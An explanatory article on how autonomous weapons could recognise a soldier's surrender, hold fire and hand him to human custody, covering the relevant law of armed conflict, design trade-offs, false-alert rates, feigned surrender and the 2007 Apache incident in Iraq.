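# Handing Over Surrendering Soldiers from Autonomous Weapons to Human Custody

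## Surrender, quarter and weapons that cannot take prisoners

When a soldier surrenders, the law of armed conflict forbids the enemy to attack him further, and somebody then has to take him prisoner. For most of history, the people attacking him could also capture him. Artillery and aircraft made that less common, and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action after a person activates them, make it less common still.

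A loitering munition is a small aircraft with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds a target, then destroys itself in the strike. Suppose a crew has launched one to attack armed soldiers inside a set area. Its camera detects a man with a rifle at the edge of a tree line. As the weapon turns towards him, he drops the rifle and raises both hands. The nearest friendly infantry are four kilometres away and do not know he is there.

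If the weapon strikes and the gesture is a real surrender, it kills a man whom the law protects. If it flies off, he may pick up the rifle again, or another weapon may kill him. It can also keep circling without attacking, but its battery will run down, and it cannot search him, dress a wound or put him in a shelter.

One answer is a six-step handoff, in which the weapon passes the surrendering soldier to humans who can do those things.

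1. Detect: the weapon's sensors and software register signs that a person may be surrendering.
2. Hold: the weapon stops its attack on that person and keeps watching.
3. Mark: the weapon records the person's position, so that friendly forces can avoid firing there.
4. Alert: a message tells human units where the person is and what the weapon has observed.
5. Wait or walk: the person stays put until soldiers arrive, or moves towards them along a route.
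6. Custody: a receiving unit takes physical control of the person, and its side becomes responsible for that person's safety.

No autonomous weapon in service is publicly known to carry out the whole sequence. The closest evidence comes from human-operated machines, especially the drones and ground robots to which soldiers have surrendered in Ukraine.

### Autonomous and remotely operated weapons

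The usual definition of an autonomous weapon comes from the US Department of Defense. *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015) quotes the 2012 version, which covers weapons that, "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by a human operator". The current version, reproduced in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Lundgren and Wood, 2026), also includes weapons that an operator supervises and can override, as long as the weapon could act without further input.

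Governments have been working towards similar language at the United Nations. The December 2025 draft from the group of government experts on lethal autonomous weapons, which meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW GGE LAWS, 2025), describes a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without a human operator intervening in those tasks. A weapon still counts if a human set the target's parameters beforehand, so the loitering munition over the tree line would count as autonomous even though its crew set what it searches for. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep the characterization in the group's draft report (ICRC, 2026). The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript.

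These definitions are broad. Lundgren and Wood point out that the American one covers anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and even landmines. A landmine cannot detect a surrender or report one. A handoff only makes sense for weapons that can target people, detect a gesture of surrender and break off an attack.

A remotely operated weapon is a drone or ground robot with a human operator who decides its attacks from a distance. According to the ICRC's *Frequently Asked Questions* on drones, operators identify targets, control the weapon and decide when to fire, with the same legal responsibilities as the pilot of a crewed aircraft. The airframe doesn't show whether a weapon is remotely operated, because the same model of loitering munition might choose its own target on one flight and have a human choose it on the next.

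When a soldier raises his hands to a remotely operated drone, a human operator recognises the surrender and holds fire. The operator may not see the soldier clearly. The ICRC notes that the low-resolution analogue cameras on cheap first-person-view drones often make it hard to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. Because the operator makes the decision, a successful surrender to such a drone is very little evidence about whether an autonomous weapon would detect a surrender and hold fire. It is decent evidence about the later steps of a handoff, when the soldier walks to the infantry and meets them, since an autonomous weapon would play much the same part in those steps.

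### What the rules require

The Hague Regulations, annexed to the *Convention Respecting the Laws and Customs of War on Land* (1907), contain two of the basic rules on surrender and quarter. Article 23(c) forbids killing or wounding an enemy who has laid down his arms, or no longer has any means of defence, and has "surrendered at discretion". This is an old term for surrendering unconditionally. The legal scholar Michael Cottier, in a commentary excerpted by the Case Matrix Network, explains it as no longer being willing to fight and not resisting capture. Article 23(d) makes it unlawful "to declare that no quarter will be given". Quarter means sparing enemies who surrender or can no longer fight.

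*Additional Protocol I of 1977*, a treaty on international armed conflicts that supplements the Geneva Conventions, restates and widens both rules. Article 40 forbids a force to order that there be no survivors, to threaten an adversary with this, or to conduct hostilities on that basis. Article 41(1) forbids attacks on anyone whom the attacker recognises as *hors de combat*, French for "out of the fight", and equally on anyone whom the attacker ought to recognise as such "in the circumstances". Under Article 41(2) a person is hors de combat in any of these cases:

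- he is in the power of an adverse party;
- he "clearly expresses an intention to surrender";
- he is unconscious, or wounds or sickness have otherwise incapacitated him, and he therefore cannot defend himself.

In all of these cases, the person keeps the protection only if he "abstains from any hostile act and does not attempt to escape".

The proviso is important for a weapon that has to keep watching someone. One commentary in the Case Matrix Network's collection describes hostile acts as those showing that a person is still taking part in the battle or directly supporting it. *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* (Jasutis, Mikova and Cernejute, 2023) reports that New Zealand's military manual counts attempts to send radio messages among them. A machine overhead might therefore have to distinguish a soldier giving his position to his own artillery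 from one calling the surrender hotline that Ukraine runs for Russian troops.

*List of Customary Rules of International Humanitarian Law*, Henckaerts's 2005 summary of a large ICRC study, includes matching rules from customary law, which binds states whether or not they have joined a particular treaty. Rule 46 prohibits ordering that no quarter will be given, threatening an adversary with this, or conducting hostilities on this basis. Rule 47 prohibits attacking people "recognized as hors de combat". Its list is nearly the same as Article 41's, but adds shipwreck, and it has the same proviso. Both rules apply in civil wars and wars between states.

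Rule 47 covers people whom the attacker has recognised as hors de combat, while Article 41 also covers those whom the attacker *should* have recognised, a difference that could matter for machines. Under the treaty's wording, if the circumstances made the surrender plain, the software's failure to detect raised hands does not excuse the attacker. It is uncertain how much weight a court would give to the shorter wording of the customary rule. An old naval case, the trial of Helmuth von Ruchteschell, who commanded a German raider in the Second World War, is consistent with the treaty's approach. The Judge Advocate advised the court that it could convict him even if no signal of surrender had reached his ship, provided he had "deliberately or recklessly avoided any question of surrender" by making it impossible for the other ship to signal.

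### Three duties that people run together

The word "quarter" often covers several obligations at once. In *Denial of Quarter (Rules 46–48)*, Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck (2005) describe the duty to grant quarter as a ban on attacking people hors de combat on the battlefield, but the first rule they list, Rule 46, is about orders and threats. For a handoff, these obligations need to be separated because they fall on different people at different times.

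The duty not to attack a person who has surrendered binds whoever conducts the attack. It requires only restraint, and under Article 41 it begins when the person clearly expresses the intention to surrender. Lawyers dispute how this works when the only enemy present is an aircraft. Cottier describes the ban on attack as covering the period between a soldier becoming hors de combat and reaching a more secure status, such as that of a prisoner of war. Nearly all of the handoff happens in that period. The soldier has not yet been guarded, registered or taken to a camp, and the ban on attacking him is then most of his legal protection.

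The duty not to order or threaten that there be no survivors concerns how a force plans and commands. Henckaerts and Doswald-Beck note that it binds everyone who takes a direct part in hostilities but matters most for commanders. The Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court, as extracted on the University of Nottingham's *Denial of quarter* page, lists "declaring that no quarter will be given" as a war crime. On that wording, the declaration is a crime even if nobody dies. With an autonomous weapon, the duty applies to the decisions people make before launch about what the weapon may attack and whether anything can make it stop.

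The duty to protect prisoners begins later and demands far more. The *Geneva Convention relative to the Treatment of Prisoners of War*, the third of the 1949 conventions, applies from the time people "fall into the power of the enemy". The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in a judgment that the Case Matrix Network quotes, read that phrase widely enough to include soldiers who became prisoners without fighting. Article 12 makes the detaining state responsible for them, whichever unit happened to capture them. The state must treat them humanely, protect them from violence and intimidation, and move them out of the combat zone as soon as possible. During the move it must give them enough food and water and whatever clothing and medical care they need, and it must list their names. (If captors cannot evacuate prisoners in the way the convention provides, Additional Protocol I requires their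 release, with all feasible precautions for their safety.)

Holding fire does not fulfil the duty to protect surrendered soldiers from violence by others. In the Essen lynching case, after the Second World War, a German captain sent three Allied prisoners off with an escort and ordered the escort not to interfere if civilians molested them. A crowd murdered the prisoners. The court sentenced the captain to death and imprisoned a private from the escort who was charged only with standing by. The situation would be similar if an autonomous weapon circled and watched while someone else killed a surrendered man, except that the man would not yet clearly be a prisoner.

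One order can breach all of these duties. Prosecutors charged the German general Nikolaus von Falkenhorst over an order of October 1942 that incited his troops to refuse quarter to Allied commandos and to kill any they had already captured. That may be part of why people treat the duties as one. They are easy to distinguish in the case of the loitering munition. If it flies on without attacking the man, the ban on attack has been met, but nobody has yet done anything to protect him as a prisoner.

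### What soldiers do when they accept a surrender

Jasutis and colleagues wrote their guide for DCAF, a Geneva research centre on the governance of armed forces and police. They divide a surrender into three stages and list what the capturing soldiers do at each.

In an *attempted surrender*, the person giving up must make that intention clear, normally by laying down weapons and raising hands. Opposing soldiers stop shooting at anyone who gives such signs, but keep their guns trained on them and cover the surrounding ground, since others on the surrendering person's side may still be fighting. An armed drone with a good camera could do a fair amount of this.

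The machine lacks the means to carry out the *processing surrender* stage. The soldiers tell the person to put down weapons before approaching, to come slowly and not to run, and may then tell them to lie down or stand against a wall. They restrain the person and search for hidden weapons, equipment and documents of intelligence value. The guide warns against blindfolds or hoods, because prisoners may think they are about to be executed and start to fight, or shout to their comrades not to surrender.

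A drone can give instructions if it carries a loudspeaker, as some remotely operated ones in Ukraine do. Instructions make it easier to interpret what people do next, so a weapon that cannot speak to them has less evidence to judge by. The guide gives the example of forty soldiers who lay down their weapons 200 metres away and walk over. At 50 metres, twenty of them start running. They may be attacking or fleeing fire from their own side, and knowing whether anyone had told them to walk helps in judging which.

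Restraining and searching someone requires hands. The guide recounts *Korbely v. Hungary*, a European Court of Human Rights case about the 1956 uprising. One insurgent told a group of officers that he and his companions were unarmed, although their leader had a handgun in his coat pocket, where a camera would not reliably have found it. The leader drew the gun during an argument, and the officers' men shot him.

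Restraining a prisoner is a further difficulty. If an unarmed prisoner struggles while soldiers are tying him up, they may use all reasonable and necessary means to restrain him, but they may not attack him. A loitering munition cannot use force short of an attack, because its warhead is its only means of force.

A surrender is a *completed surrender* once the captors have satisfied themselves that it is genuine and unconditional and that the person is no longer a threat. The person has then fallen into their power. The soldiers document the prisoner and pass him to military police or put him somewhere safe. US Marine training summarizes the captors' tasks with the acronym STRESS: search, tag, report, evacuate, segregate, safeguard. A drone could do the reporting and might lead the way during evacuation, but the other tasks need people on the ground.

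Under DCAF's scheme, a weapon cannot complete a surrender on its own, because completion depends on a judgment that someone normally makes by searching the prisoner. Jasutis and colleagues hold that the ban on attack already applies before then, as soon as a person has clearly expressed the intention to surrender. Hours could pass between that moment and the search.

Scholars have paid more attention to whether a machine could understand a gesture of surrender. Sparrow's article, which discusses that question at length, argues that picking out a human body and a rifle is much easier than telling that the person has dropped the rifle, left cover and raised his hands, and that the meaning of such signals depends on context and intention. He expected the difficulty to last perhaps several decades. In a footnote, he described the question of whether autonomous weapons can *accept* surrender as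 neglected, but set it aside for lack of space. Progress in machine vision does little to answer that second question, because a weapon that read every gesture correctly would still have nobody with it to search the person surrendering. The ICRC's guidance on drones mentions the problem in one sentence, giving safe evacuation, detention and basic care as examples of the practical difficulties.

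## What the weapon does when it detects a possible surrender

If a soldier raises his hands when a loitering munition is already turning towards him, its software has a few seconds to break off the attack. The weapon must then do something useful until soldiers arrive to take him into custody or its battery runs out. The operator of a remotely operated drone could improvise, but an autonomous weapon can do only what its designers provided for.

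Engineers often describe such behaviour as a state machine, in which the system is always in one of a few states and set conditions move it from one to another. No armed force appears to have published one for surrender. A workable version would need roughly these six states.

| State | What the weapon does | What ends the state |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking | Closes on a person who fits its target description | It detects signs of surrender, or it strikes |
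| Possible surrender | Breaks off, keeps its distance and looks for longer | The signs persist, or a closer look shows that nobody was surrendering |
| Hold and track | Follows the person without attacking, acknowledges him and alerts human units | Soldiers take custody, the weapon has to leave, or the person fights or tries to escape |
| Handed over | Stops following him | Nothing further; the weapon's part is over |
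| Released | Leaves without attacking, after passing on his last position | Another weapon or a human unit finds him |
| Attack resumed | Treats him as a target again | New signs of surrender, or a strike |

The weapon should hold fire on slight evidence of surrender and require stronger evidence before ending the hold. *A Deployment Study of Identity-Gated Drone Gesture Control* (Salih, Chaabeni and Aït Oufroukh, 2026) shows how software can do this. It describes a small indoor toy drone that obeys hand signals only when it can see the face of an enrolled user. The software accepts the user once a face-match score reaches 0.55, and withdraws acceptance only after the score has stayed below 0.45 for three checks in a row. The gap between the thresholds keeps the drone from switching back and forth when the video is poor. The designers made acceptance hard to get because accepting a stranger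 gives him control of the drone, while rejecting the real user only makes him repeat a gesture. For a weapon, failing to recognize a real surrender is the worse error, so the bar for holding fire should be low.

To move from detecting a possible surrender to a hold, the weapon needs a camera that can show hands and a discarded rifle, a thermal sensor at night, and somewhere reasonably safe to fly while it observes. The hold requires endurance and software that can follow one person among several. The weapon also needs some way to acknowledge the person, because a man who raises his hands to a silent aircraft doesn't know whether it has detected the gesture and may well run. A loudspeaker is best, though a light or an agreed flight pattern might do.

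An attack can lawfully resume in two situations, which call for different evidence. In the first, a closer look shows that a soldier who seemed to be surrendering was only lifting a crate onto a truck, so he was never protected by surrender. In the second, he did surrender but then went back for his rifle. If the weapon leaves because its battery is low, its departure alone doesn't make a surrendered soldier a lawful target again, because the proviso in Article 41 mentions only hostile acts and attempts to escape.

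### Two early designs

Nyagudi Musandu, an independent researcher in Nairobi, published one of the earliest designs to include surrender. In *Humanitarian Algorithms*, Musandu (2014) proposed that a weapon compile a record each time it senses a target, including the time, the target's behaviour, whether the target seemed hostile, friendly or neutral, and the weapon's remaining fuel and endurance. The record's contents would then trigger one of fourteen rules. Under Rule 8, the "target-surrendered switch rule", the weapon continuously tracks a target that has complied with a demand to surrender, but does not attack it. Rule 10 covers aborting in flight, for example when a missile is closing on what seemed to be a man planting a roadside bomb but turns out to be a toddler playing marbles.

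If a record triggers more than one rule, the weapon cancels any pending actions and waits for a new record. Conflicting evidence, such as raised hands with a rifle still slung across the chest, would therefore stop an attack by default. It would presumably also stop the tracking, which is a drawback.

Rule 8 also applies only after someone makes a demand. It would not cover the man at the tree line, who raised his hands unprompted, and a weapon with no loudspeaker could never trigger it. Still, a demand is a good way to confirm a surrender, because obeying an instruction is better evidence than raised arms alone. Failure to obey is poor evidence that a man is not surrendering, since he may be wounded, deafened by shelling or unable to understand the language. Musandu gave no condition for ending the tracking and published neither code nor tests.

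In *A Cross-Frequency Protective Emblem* (2023), Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues at the German armed forces' university and staff college approach the problem from military medicine and propose an equivalent of the red cross that a weapon's sensors could detect. They were responding partly to an incident in Ukraine in which a remotely operated drone dropped grenades on an apparently injured soldier. They suggest radar beacons for hospitals. Surrendering and wounded soldiers carry no beacon, so the weapon would have to recognise them from their posture and situation, using ordinary and thermal cameras.

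To build the recogniser, they propose that researchers collect drone footage from social media and military archives, label it, and train a model to sort people into protected and unprotected. If the model detected a protected person, another routine would either ask the operator to abort the attack or abort it automatically and disarm the weapon. They warn that the model must distinguish protected people from soldiers lying in ambush, who can look much like the wounded from above. They did not build the dataset, so they report no error rates. Their design also does not provide for the weapon to stay with the person after the attack ends, which is most of what a hold involves.

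Another suggestion is to put a radio tag in every rifle in the world and have weapons spare anyone without one, but an army could then protect all its soldiers by removing the tags. Sparrow had considered a beacon that troops switch on to surrender, which he found plausible for ships, aircraft and tanks but wildly implausible for militias. The beacon would also help only if it were the sole valid way to surrender, because weapons would otherwise still have to recognise raised hands. Under that rule, a soldier who had lost his beacon could not surrender to a machine.

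### Weapons that can abort but cannot stay

Suppose the munition is diving at 50 metres per second and is 100 metres from the man when he drops the rifle. It would reach him in two seconds. Computing speed is unlikely to be the main obstacle, because Salih and colleagues measured a median of about 19 thousandths of a second from camera image to command on the toy drone. At that drone's 22 frames a second, the camera would capture about 45 images in two seconds, many of them shaky or blurred. The weapon must decide from the early ones, because it also needs time and height to pull out of the dive.

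A weapon that is too low to climb away may still be able to steer into empty ground or destroy itself. Hinck and colleagues propose self-destruction for missiles, while a drone that carries a separate payload can withhold it. A munition that destroys itself spares the soldier but leaves him unobserved, and at most it can transmit his position first.

A short battery causes the same problem more slowly. Suppose the munition can fly for 40 minutes and has already used 30. The infantry are four kilometres away, an hour's walk over easy ground and longer under fire, so the hold will run out about 50 minutes before they arrive. The munition doesn't need to save power for a return flight, so it can use all its remaining battery on the hold except what it needs to carry its warhead well away from the man. The toy drone's software checks the battery before anything else and lands the drone at 15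 per cent, whatever the user is signalling.

Another weapon could take over. Musandu's records are meant to pass between machines so that one can hand a task to another. He notes that when several targets are moving, a swap usually needs an extra robot to avoid losing a target. A surrendering soldier who starts walking would be easy to lose during a swap, especially among others in the same uniform.

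The law has long tolerated some weapons that can't abort an attack. Sparrow's example is the American Mk 48 torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes at maximum range, long enough for the target ship to surrender. He considers the sinking in that case a tragedy but not a war crime, provided the ship was a lawful target at launch and had shown no sign of surrendering. He says such weapons are on a "tight leash" because a person has looked at the possible targets just before firing. A weapon on a "long leash" travels or waits for a long time, or has wide freedom to choose its target, and nobody has checked whether the particular person it attacks has surrendered. Sparrow says he remains conflicted about long-leash weapons that cannot recognise surrender. The loitering munition over the tree line is on a long leash until it starts its dive, so the torpedo is a weak justification for building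 it without a way to abort.

### How well machines recognise surrender

Scholars disagree about how hard it is for a machine to recognize surrender. Sparrow treats surrender as an intention, which a machine would have to infer from context. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, replies that the law protects a person who *clearly expresses* the intention, and that attackers have no duty to guess at unexpressed intentions. On that view, the machine needs to detect a few conventional acts, such as laying down arms and raising hands. Wood holds that machines can do this reliably and that some existing systems already do.

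Wood has the better reading of the treaty, at least for clear cases, but there is little evidence that machines can recognise surrender. He cites South Korean sentry guns, though he writes in a note only that they "are claimed" to recognise several signs of surrender. *Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (2021), which proposed that AI identify protected symbols and basic signs of surrender, rated such problems as ranging from "easy to difficult, but not impossible".

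No dataset of surrendering people and no measured error rate for a surrender detector appear to have been published in 2025 or 2026, though an armed force could have both and keep them secret. In *Lawful Operational Safeguards in AI Systems*, Nardacci (2026) argues for surrender recognition on legal grounds, saying that where a machine acts faster than a human can assess the scene, a built-in check may be the only one that works in time. For *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026) prepared image sets for military detection in thermal and night-time views, which is closer to finding a soldier than to telling what he is doing. The lack of surrender data is consistent with Vasankari's (2026) argument, in the doctoral dissertation *War Machine Learning*, that data is the main constraint on military AI.

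The nearest measurements come from drones that recognise hand signals, and the results depend heavily on how the classifier is tested. Salih and colleagues trained a classifier on seven gestures made by one person. Its accuracy was 99.7 per cent on test images from the same recording session as the training images, and averaged 91 per cent on sessions it had not trained on. With the drone's own camera, accuracy was 78 per cent on the ground and averaged 85 per cent in flight. The user stood less than a metre away. In flight, the classifier recognised the signal for "back" in only about a third of the images.

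High scores in this field are also suspect because the test conditions differ from those on a battlefield. Chang Liu and Tamás Szirányi reported in 2021 that their system could read ten rescue gestures from a drone with over 99 per cent accuracy. Varga (2026), in *On the Evaluation Protocol of "Gesture Recognition for UAV-Based Rescue Operation"*, pointed out that all the data came from six people, and that a random split had put the same six in both the training and test sets. The test therefore could not show how well the system would read the gestures of someone new to it, such as a surrendering soldier. *UAV Control with Vision-based Hand Gesture Recognition over Edge-Computing* (2025) reports 96 per cent accuracy overall and a false positive rate below 2 per cent, but accuracy fell to almost 90 per cent at five metres. A loitering munition would be much further away, and the soldier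 would never have learned its gestures and might have only one usable arm.

Sparrow sets out three standards that a surrender detector might have to meet:

- *The empirical standard* asks it to match what soldiers actually achieve in the field, including the careless ones.
- *The reasonable expectation standard* asks it to match soldiers who make every reasonable effort to find out whether an enemy has surrendered.
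- *Perfection* asks for close to 100 per cent accuracy, on the ground that a surrendered person has a right not to be attacked at all, and that machines need not share human limits.

He doesn't choose between them, though he thinks that people who judge the laws of war by their consequences should accept the empirical standard. Applying it requires knowing how often soldiers miss a surrender, and data on that are about as scarce as the data for machines. The reasonable expectation standard is closest to Article 41's wording, "should be recognized". A weapon could meet either of the human standards for missed surrenders by holding fire on almost everyone. That would be merciful in the short run but would make its alerts nearly useless.

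### Why most alerts could be false

Suppose a detector observes 1,000 people, of whom 20 are surrendering. If it catches 95 per cent of the surrenders and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the other 980 people, it produces 19 true alerts and 49 false ones. Only about 28 per cent of the 68 alerts are real.

The cause is the rarity of surrender. If *p* is the share of people who are surrendering, *s* the share of surrenders that the detector catches and *f* the share of other people it wrongly flags, then the share of alerts that are real is

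*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is small, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first unless *f* is very small. The figures are invented, but changing them shows what would help.

| Case, per 1,000 people observed | True alerts | False alerts | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 surrendering, 5% of others flagged | 19 | 49 | 28% |
| 20 surrendering, 1% of others flagged | 19 | about 10 | 66% |
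| 200 surrendering, 5% of others flagged | 190 | 40 | 83% |
| 20 surrendering, with a second, independent check as good as the first | about 18 | about 2 | 88% |

In the first row, a unit that answers every alert makes about seven trips to find two people who want to surrender. The other five trips lead to enemy soldiers who never offered to surrender, most of them presumably armed. After a few such trips, the unit will start to find reasons not to go, and the people who really are surrendering will suffer for it. With a remotely operated drone, an operator has at least looked at the man and judged whether he is surrendering before anyone sets out.

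The same detector would do much better over an encircled garrison that has run out of food, where surrender is common, than over an ordinary stretch of front. In theory, a second check helps a great deal, although it means missing one more surrender in twenty. It helps less in practice because the errors are seldom independent. An operator looking at the same blurred footage will often make the same mistake as the software, and the software will often repeat its own mistake if it only analyses more images. When Salih and colleagues took a majority vote over all the in-flight images of each gesture, accuracy rose only from 85 to about 90 per cent. An instruction through a loudspeaker is a more promising check because it gives the weapon something new to observe.

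It would also make sense to require less evidence for holding fire than for sending an alert. A false hold uses a few minutes of one munition's battery, while a false alert may lead to the loss of a patrol. The weapon could hold fire on all 68 people, try to confirm each case, and call for soldiers only when the evidence improved. Some people who were genuinely surrendering would then wait longer for help, and a weapon near the end of its battery might have to send an alert marked as unconfirmed.

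### Feigned surrender

Enemy soldiers can also produce false alerts on purpose. Sparrow argues that a weapon that always holds fire when it detects a surrender would be very easy to trick. Soldiers would raise their hands whenever it threatened them, wait for it to move away, and go back to fighting. A machine could probably detect that someone had opened fire straight after surrendering. It is harder to judge what to do if the same soldier raises his hands again. Sparrow says that attacking him then would require being very confident that the first surrender was a sham and that the second has the same motive. He adds that the trick might go unpunished unless the weapon recorded it or sent the footage to people who could act on it.

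White, Kwik and Velenczei write in the Lieber Institute's *AI-on-AI Perfidy and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2026) that a method of fooling one system can quickly be used against every system like it. They call the underlying problem a compliance paradox, because the more faithfully a system respects signs of protection, the more an unscrupulous enemy gains by faking them. Soldiers are already trying to fool machine vision in other ways. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (University of Texas Radionavigation Laboratory, July 2026) describes Russian trucks painted with stripes so that AI models would fail to recognise them. Such camouflage is common in war and does not fake protected status.

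Feigned surrender is perfidy when it leads to killing, injury or capture. It is less clear whether anyone can commit perfidy against a machine, because Additional Protocol I refers to inviting an adversary's *confidence*, and software has none. White and his co-authors would instead define perfidy by its effect, so that it occurs when a false signal makes a system withhold an attack as the law requires, and the enemy then exploits that restraint to harm people. Their article is about machines deceiving other machines, but the same reasoning applies to a person who pretends to surrender. Someone who fakes surrender to a drone and then shoots it down has harmed no person, so on their definition he has probably not committed perfidy. He has still committed a hostile act, and the weapon's side may attack him again.

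The more serious danger is to the receiving unit. A man standing in a clearing with his hands up can draw soldiers into an ambush by a machine gun in the trees behind him. The weapon may have detected only the man, so during a hold it should monitor the ground around him as well as his hands, which is hard with a single camera that has a narrow field of view. The alert should state what the weapon could not observe.

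A hold ends fairly clearly when the man picks up the rifle and aims it, throws a grenade, directs fire by radio, or runs for his own lines. It is less clear what he intends if he lowers his arms, crawls into a shell hole, or reaches into a pocket, since his arms may be tired, his own side may be firing at him, or he may need a bandage. In these cases, a sensible rule would return the weapon to the possible-surrender state to look again and repeat its instructions, and let it attack only after a hostile act or a real attempt to escape. Each man loses protection only through his own actions. If one man in a group of three opens fire, the other two may still be surrendering, and a warhead that kills everyone within several metres cannot target only the man who fired.

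When a prisoner reaches into his coat, the soldier covering him may have half a second to decide whether to shoot, and if he guesses wrong he dies. An autonomous munition can wait to see what the prisoner takes out, because if he destroys it, the army has lost something it was already prepared to lose when it launched it. This is a good reason to require more patience from autonomous weapons than from infantry, and it greatly weakens the objection that a weapon holding its fire is easy to trick. The argument is weaker when the munition was protecting friendly troops from the man it is now watching, since his next shot may be at them. It also doesn't apply to the soldiers who come to take him into custody, because a trick could kill them.

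## Whether a surrender counts before any human arrives

Suppose a man at a tree line has dropped his rifle and raised his hands, and the loitering munition above him has broken off its attack, but the infantry who could capture him are still four kilometres away. Lawyers disagree about whether he has surrendered yet. Some say the law protects him as soon as he raises his hands, others once he starts obeying the aircraft, and others only when a soldier takes him into custody. The disagreement rarely matters when infantry capture someone at a trench, because all three steps happen within minutes, but in a handoff from an autonomous weapon his status could be in dispute for hours.

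The dispute began over crewed aircraft and now includes remotely operated drones. No court appears to have considered it in a case involving an autonomous weapon.

### The feasibility requirement

Under the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, an offer of surrender makes someone hors de combat only if it is genuine, it is clear and unconditional, and it is "feasible for the opposing party to accept the offer". David Wallace and Shane Reeves quote this wording from section 5.9.3.3, as it stood in January 2023, in Articles of War's *The "I Want to Live" Project and Technologically-Enabled Surrender* (2023). Jasutis and colleagues explain that "feasible" means the opposing force can take custody of the person practically and safely.

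The manual illustrates the point with two cases. In one, soldiers fire an anti-aircraft gun at an enemy aircraft, then raise their hands seconds before a second aircraft attacks them. The second aircraft's crew can't land to accept the surrender. In the other, a soldier in an infantry assault throws down his weapon 50 metres from the enemy position while his comrades keep charging. The defenders can't take him prisoner while they are fighting off the rest.

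In both examples, the attacker has too little time to break off the attack and also cannot take prisoners. If only time matters, the gunners' surrender would count once the aircraft had a chance to turn away, but if custody matters, it would never count, however long the aircraft circled. A loitering munition that can wait for half an hour has plenty of time but, like a bomber, cannot take prisoners, so the examples do not settle whether a surrender to it counts.

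Another sentence in the same section of the manual narrows the requirement by barring a force from refusing a surrender because it would be "militarily inconvenient or impractical to guard or care for detainees". William Biggerstaff and Caitlin Chiaramonte, two American majors who teach the law of war, quote it in Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023). An hour's walk to collect one prisoner is inconvenient, so the walk alone would not justify a refusal. But if the route is under fire, a commander could still call the capture unsafe and therefore infeasible, and the manual's wording gives the man at the tree line little basis for objecting.

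Under the strictest form of the feasibility view, nobody on the ground can surrender to an aircraft. On this view, a surrender is an offer that the other side accepts by taking the person into custody, and an aircrew in flight cannot do that.

Critics have found fault with each step. Jasutis and colleagues report that the ICRC regards surrender as a unilateral act, in which a soldier clearly shows that he is ceasing to fight and nobody has to agree. In *The Rule of Surrender in International Humanitarian Law*, Buchan (2018) describes surrender as an offer and an acceptance, but he holds that accepting only requires the other side to stop attacking. It may detain the person but has no duty to. The aircrew can call for soldiers who are able to take prisoners.

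### The Apache killings of 2007

US forces applied the strict view in an incident in Iraq. WikiLeaks published a log of it in October 2010, as part of a large collection of military records. Rediff, an Indian news site, reports that the incident took place in Baghdad on 22 February 2007. According to Common Dreams (2010), an Apache helicopter crew with the call sign Crazyhorse 18 was pursuing two men in a truck that allegedly carried mortar parts. The crew fired on the truck with the helicopter's cannon, and the men got out and tried to surrender.

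The crew reported this by radio. A military lawyer advised that the men "can not surrender to aircraft and are still valid targets", according to the log quoted in Channel 4 News' *Iraq's Secret War Logs*. The crew fired a missile, which missed, and the men ran into a shack. After getting approval to attack the shack, the crew destroyed it and killed both men.

Adam Roberts, an Oxford scholar of the laws of war, called the advice "dogmatic and wrong", and Buchan agrees with him. Roberts thinks ground troops can surrender to an aircraft if they do it clearly and unequivocally. Mark Ellis, the director of the International Bar Association, told Channel 4 News that a pilot who sees someone surrendering has to pull back, whether the person is surrendering to a soldier, a tank or an aircraft.

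The killings are harder to judge than the lawyer's advice. After coming out to surrender, the men got back into the truck and drove north, according to a line in the longer extract that Common Dreams printed. Most retellings omit that line. Anyone who tries to escape loses protection under Article 41, so a different lawyer could have approved the attack for that reason. It is hard to tell whether the men were trying to escape. The helicopter had just fired on them, and they may not have known whether its crew had accepted their surrender or what to do next. The lawyer's stated reason did not depend on their driving off, and it would have applied equally if they had stood beside the truck with their hands up for as long as the helicopter could stay.

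Other entries in the same collection show American aircrews doing what the lawyer's advice implied they could not. Channel 4 News quotes three of them:

- A crew fired eight rockets at a white truck. Two men got out and surrendered to the aircraft, and a quick reaction force came and detained them.
- A wounded man surrendered to a helicopter team that had clearance to attack him. Ground troops, including bomb disposal specialists, moved in and detained him.
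- A helicopter team attacked three insurgents who had fled on a motorcycle and killed two. The third surrendered, and the team kept him under what the log calls "visual apprehension" until soldiers arrived to detain him.

Channel 4 could not verify the logs independently, and such records are a poor guide to how often crews accepted surrenders. In another case, it found video of a man walking into the open with raised hands moments before an Apache crew fired on him, but the matching log has no record of his raised hands. Still, the motorcycle case is very close to a handoff, because the crew stopped attacking, watched the man and waited for a receiving unit. People rather than software held fire, but the case shows that capture can be feasible for a force even when the aircraft it sent cannot land and search someone.

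### Deciding case by case

According to Biggerstaff and Chiaramonte, the predominant view is that whether a surrender counts depends on the circumstances. They find this view in two restatements of the law written by groups of experts, the Oslo Manual and the Manual on International Law Applicable to Air and Missile Warfare. Under Rule 104 of the Oslo Manual, a surrender to an aircraft *may* be invalid if taking the soldiers into custody is not feasible in the circumstances.

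The Oslo experts considered an aircraft that finds a tank behind enemy lines with its crew standing beside it, hands raised. They argued at length about whether such a surrender was genuine and did not agree. Some thought it could be genuine whether or not anyone could take the crew into custody. Others thought a surrender to an aircraft could never be genuine, because the aircrew could not accept it. A third group would decide case by case, considering, for example, whether the aircraft was close enough to its own side's ground troops for a capture to be realistic.

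"Genuine" is an odd word for the problem, because a tank crew who want to become prisoners are sincere whether or not a truck can reach them. Calling their surrender false because nobody can come to take them in implies that they are trying to deceive.

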